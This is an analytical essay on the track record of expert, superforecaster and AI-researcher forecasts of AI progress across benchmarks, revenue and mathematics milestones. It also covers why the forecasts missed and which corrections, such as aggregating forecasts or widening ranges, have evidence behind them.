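In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was too low for the question as worded,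 which counted the highest score even if luck contributed to it. But the result is poor evidence of how far the experts misjudged the models' ability.

Another early result is more favourable to the panel. In April and May 2026, it forecast the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The question's starting figure was 1.5 hours. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that would have grown to about 5.8 hours by December, close to Todd's forecast of 6, so the panel expected a clear slowdown. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd counts the panel's forecast as another underestimate. But the best figure in October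 was still 3 to 4 hours, so the panel's forecast may prove closer than his.

The panel's forecasts of when AI will beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench look too late. Good Judgment reports median dates between 2028 and 2033, but the Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that several systems had probably matched the score already. The forecasts could still come true, since they require AI to beat the score rather than match it.

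### Surveys of AI researchers

Older surveys of AI researchers seem at first to show much better judgement. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and others asked 352 researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In 2023, Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and called them "just right". AI had reached six milestones sooner than the median forecast, while six others had come later or were still unmet. The only outcome outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

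The survey's forecasts looked balanced overall because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Planned Obsolescence notes that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers had expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. Someone who used the survey to forecast a single task would usually have been too early or too late, depending on the kind of task.

The grade is also out of date. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, a milestone that could not affect Alexander's count in 2023. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which makes the forecast about 40 years too late.

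Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time AI reached nine milestones sooner than forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. They also forecast that AI would win at poker in 2027, but a program had already done so in 2019.

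Alexander suspects that many respondents say "five to ten years" for anything that sounds moderately hard, whatever the current year is, instead of forecasting a date. Six years passed between the two surveys, and the typical forecast date was three years later in the second. If people always say six years, those asked in 2017 will be exactly right about something that happens in 2023, and those asked in 2022 will predict it five years too late. On this view, the first survey's success was largely luck.

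The wording of the question also greatly affected forecasts. In 2016, researchers gave 2061 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the answer was 2138. Such a small change in wording should not move the answer by 77 years if people have a worked-out view of when AI will reach human level. Sarma and colleagues add that the researchers who reply may be more optimistic about their field than those who don't. However, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates.

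The largest recent miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Experts had been divided in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

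### What misled the forecasters

Some forecasters started from an old revenue figure. The AI Digest survey gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that came from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's figure, while revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8 from the end of 2024. With the same growth factor and the right starting figure, the forecast would have been almost $22 billion. So the old figure accounts for about half of the error, measured as a ratio, and the underestimated growth accounts for the other half.

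People also worked from an outdated score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found them reasoning from 55% after o3 had reached 71.7%. The lower starting point may have made the median forecast more accurate, since it was still too high. The expert panel's question about task length also started from 1.5 hours, less than three weeks before the result for a much stronger model came out.

Several people who explained their forecasts for Cybench made a different mistake. They called the test hard without putting a number on its difficulty, and they didn't extend the existing trend. The best system's score of 35% already reflected that difficulty, just as chess programs' ratings already reflected the weakness with passed pawns that made Robert Hyatt postpone his forecast in 1993. Some respondents also thought companies would hide high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny, which would affect published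 results but not the systems' ability.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, like the hype that had led to earlier disappointments (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*). He saw only a small part of the tournament, but the superforecasters' spending forecasts fit his account. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had reportedly cost $63 million by 2023. Rémi Coulom's guess that Go would take ten more years was also based on slower progress than the long-run trend.

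One of the two causes Todd gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous months would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Someone who expected 10 would think that 14 months of progress would take about 20. That error is modest compared with Todd's on FrontierMath, where scores passed his December 2026 forecast within about four months of his making it, when he had allowed 16.

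His other mistake, which probably mattered more, was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since the odds roughly double in both cases. Doubling the percentage only has this effect at low scores. Going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six.

People can also react too strongly to one new result. After o3's result, forecasts for FrontierMath went from too low to too high. Epoch AI's analyst expected a score well over 50% and considered 75% reasonable, partly because about three quarters of the problems were labelled as undergraduate or graduate level. The labels were a poor guide to which problems models could solve.

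A forecast can have a good central estimate and still be overconfident because its range is much too narrow. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Before any of the answers were known, Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could show that the respondents were overconfident. He had asked for ranges that would contain the truth 90% of the time, so if people had judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 90% of their ranges should contain the true value. On a question about programming contests, anyone could have answered "0 to 100%", yet no value lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the respondents had to be wrong.

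The AI Digest respondents did much better. Their 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, varying from 70% to 87%, and 58% of the time on revenue. Only about 40% of those who answered the benchmark questions gave a range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The respondents were also forecasting one year ahead instead of two to five. People seem able to judge their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well over a year, but there is no good evidence that they can over longer periods.

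### Which corrections have evidence behind them

Combining forecasts has the best support. If individual errors are independent apart from a part that everyone shares, the average of n forecasts has

error² = shared error² + (individual spread)² / n

Combining forecasts helped a lot across the tournament's 38 questions, but it could do little about a belief that most participants shared. Suppose forecasts of a score scatter by 15 points around a group average that is 10 points too low. A typical individual's error is then 18 points, while the average of 100 forecasts is off by only about 10. But if the group is 37 points too low, as the MATH forecasters were, then with the same scatter, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the error only from about 40 points to 37. Taking the median gives much the same result.

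The choice of forecasters still matters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for combined superforecasters and 0.195 for combined ordinary forecasters on general questions. But the tournament's superforecasters did worse than its experts on AI benchmarks, so a good record on political questions is not a good reason to give someone's AI forecasts extra weight. Combining forecasts also seems to help less on AI than on other topics. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions in which the site's combined forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI.

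Discussing forecasts is a less reliable way to improve them than combining them. The tournament's superforecasters and experts argued for months and still disagreed about the largest risks. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's article found that the experts' forecasts of the cost of future training runs started much higher than the superforecasters' and came down after discussion. Both groups ended with medians between $100 million and $180 million for the most expensive run in 2030. If GPT-4's reported cost of $63 million is right, those medians imply less than a threefold increase in seven years.

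Starting from the trend also has reasonable support, since neither individual forecasters nor their median forecast beat a simple trend in the tournament. A forecaster who departs from the trend should be able to say by how much and why. This advice doesn't help with a test like MATH in 2021, which had no useful trend. Checking that the starting figure is current takes almost no effort, and the revenue example shows how much it can matter, but nobody has run an experiment to measure the benefit.

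How much to widen forecast ranges can be estimated from how often they have contained the truth. If errors follow a bell curve and the central forecasts are not biased, a 90% range that contains the truth only half the time needs to be about 2.4 times as wide. An 80% range that contains it 58% of the time, as the revenue ranges did, needs to be about 1.6 times as wide. No one seems to have tested this kind of correction on AI forecasts. It would also be the wrong fix where the central forecast is badly off, because it extends the range equally in both directions.

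Since 2021, people have often predicted that AI progress would come later than it did, but the record supports moving forecasts earlier only for language, programming and mathematics. Doing so would have made the forecasts for self-driving cars, the 2016 forecasts for robotics and the SWE-bench forecast for 2025 less accurate.

People may forecast better by correcting for their own past errors. After the MATH result surprised him, Steinhardt published forecasts in mid-2022 for the following summer. The actual scores fell close to the middle of his forecast ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Todd also says his forecasts improved once he noticed his two mistakes. Two benchmark results and one person's judgement of his own work are not much evidence, but anyone could check Steinhardt's forecasts because they had numbers and a deadline.
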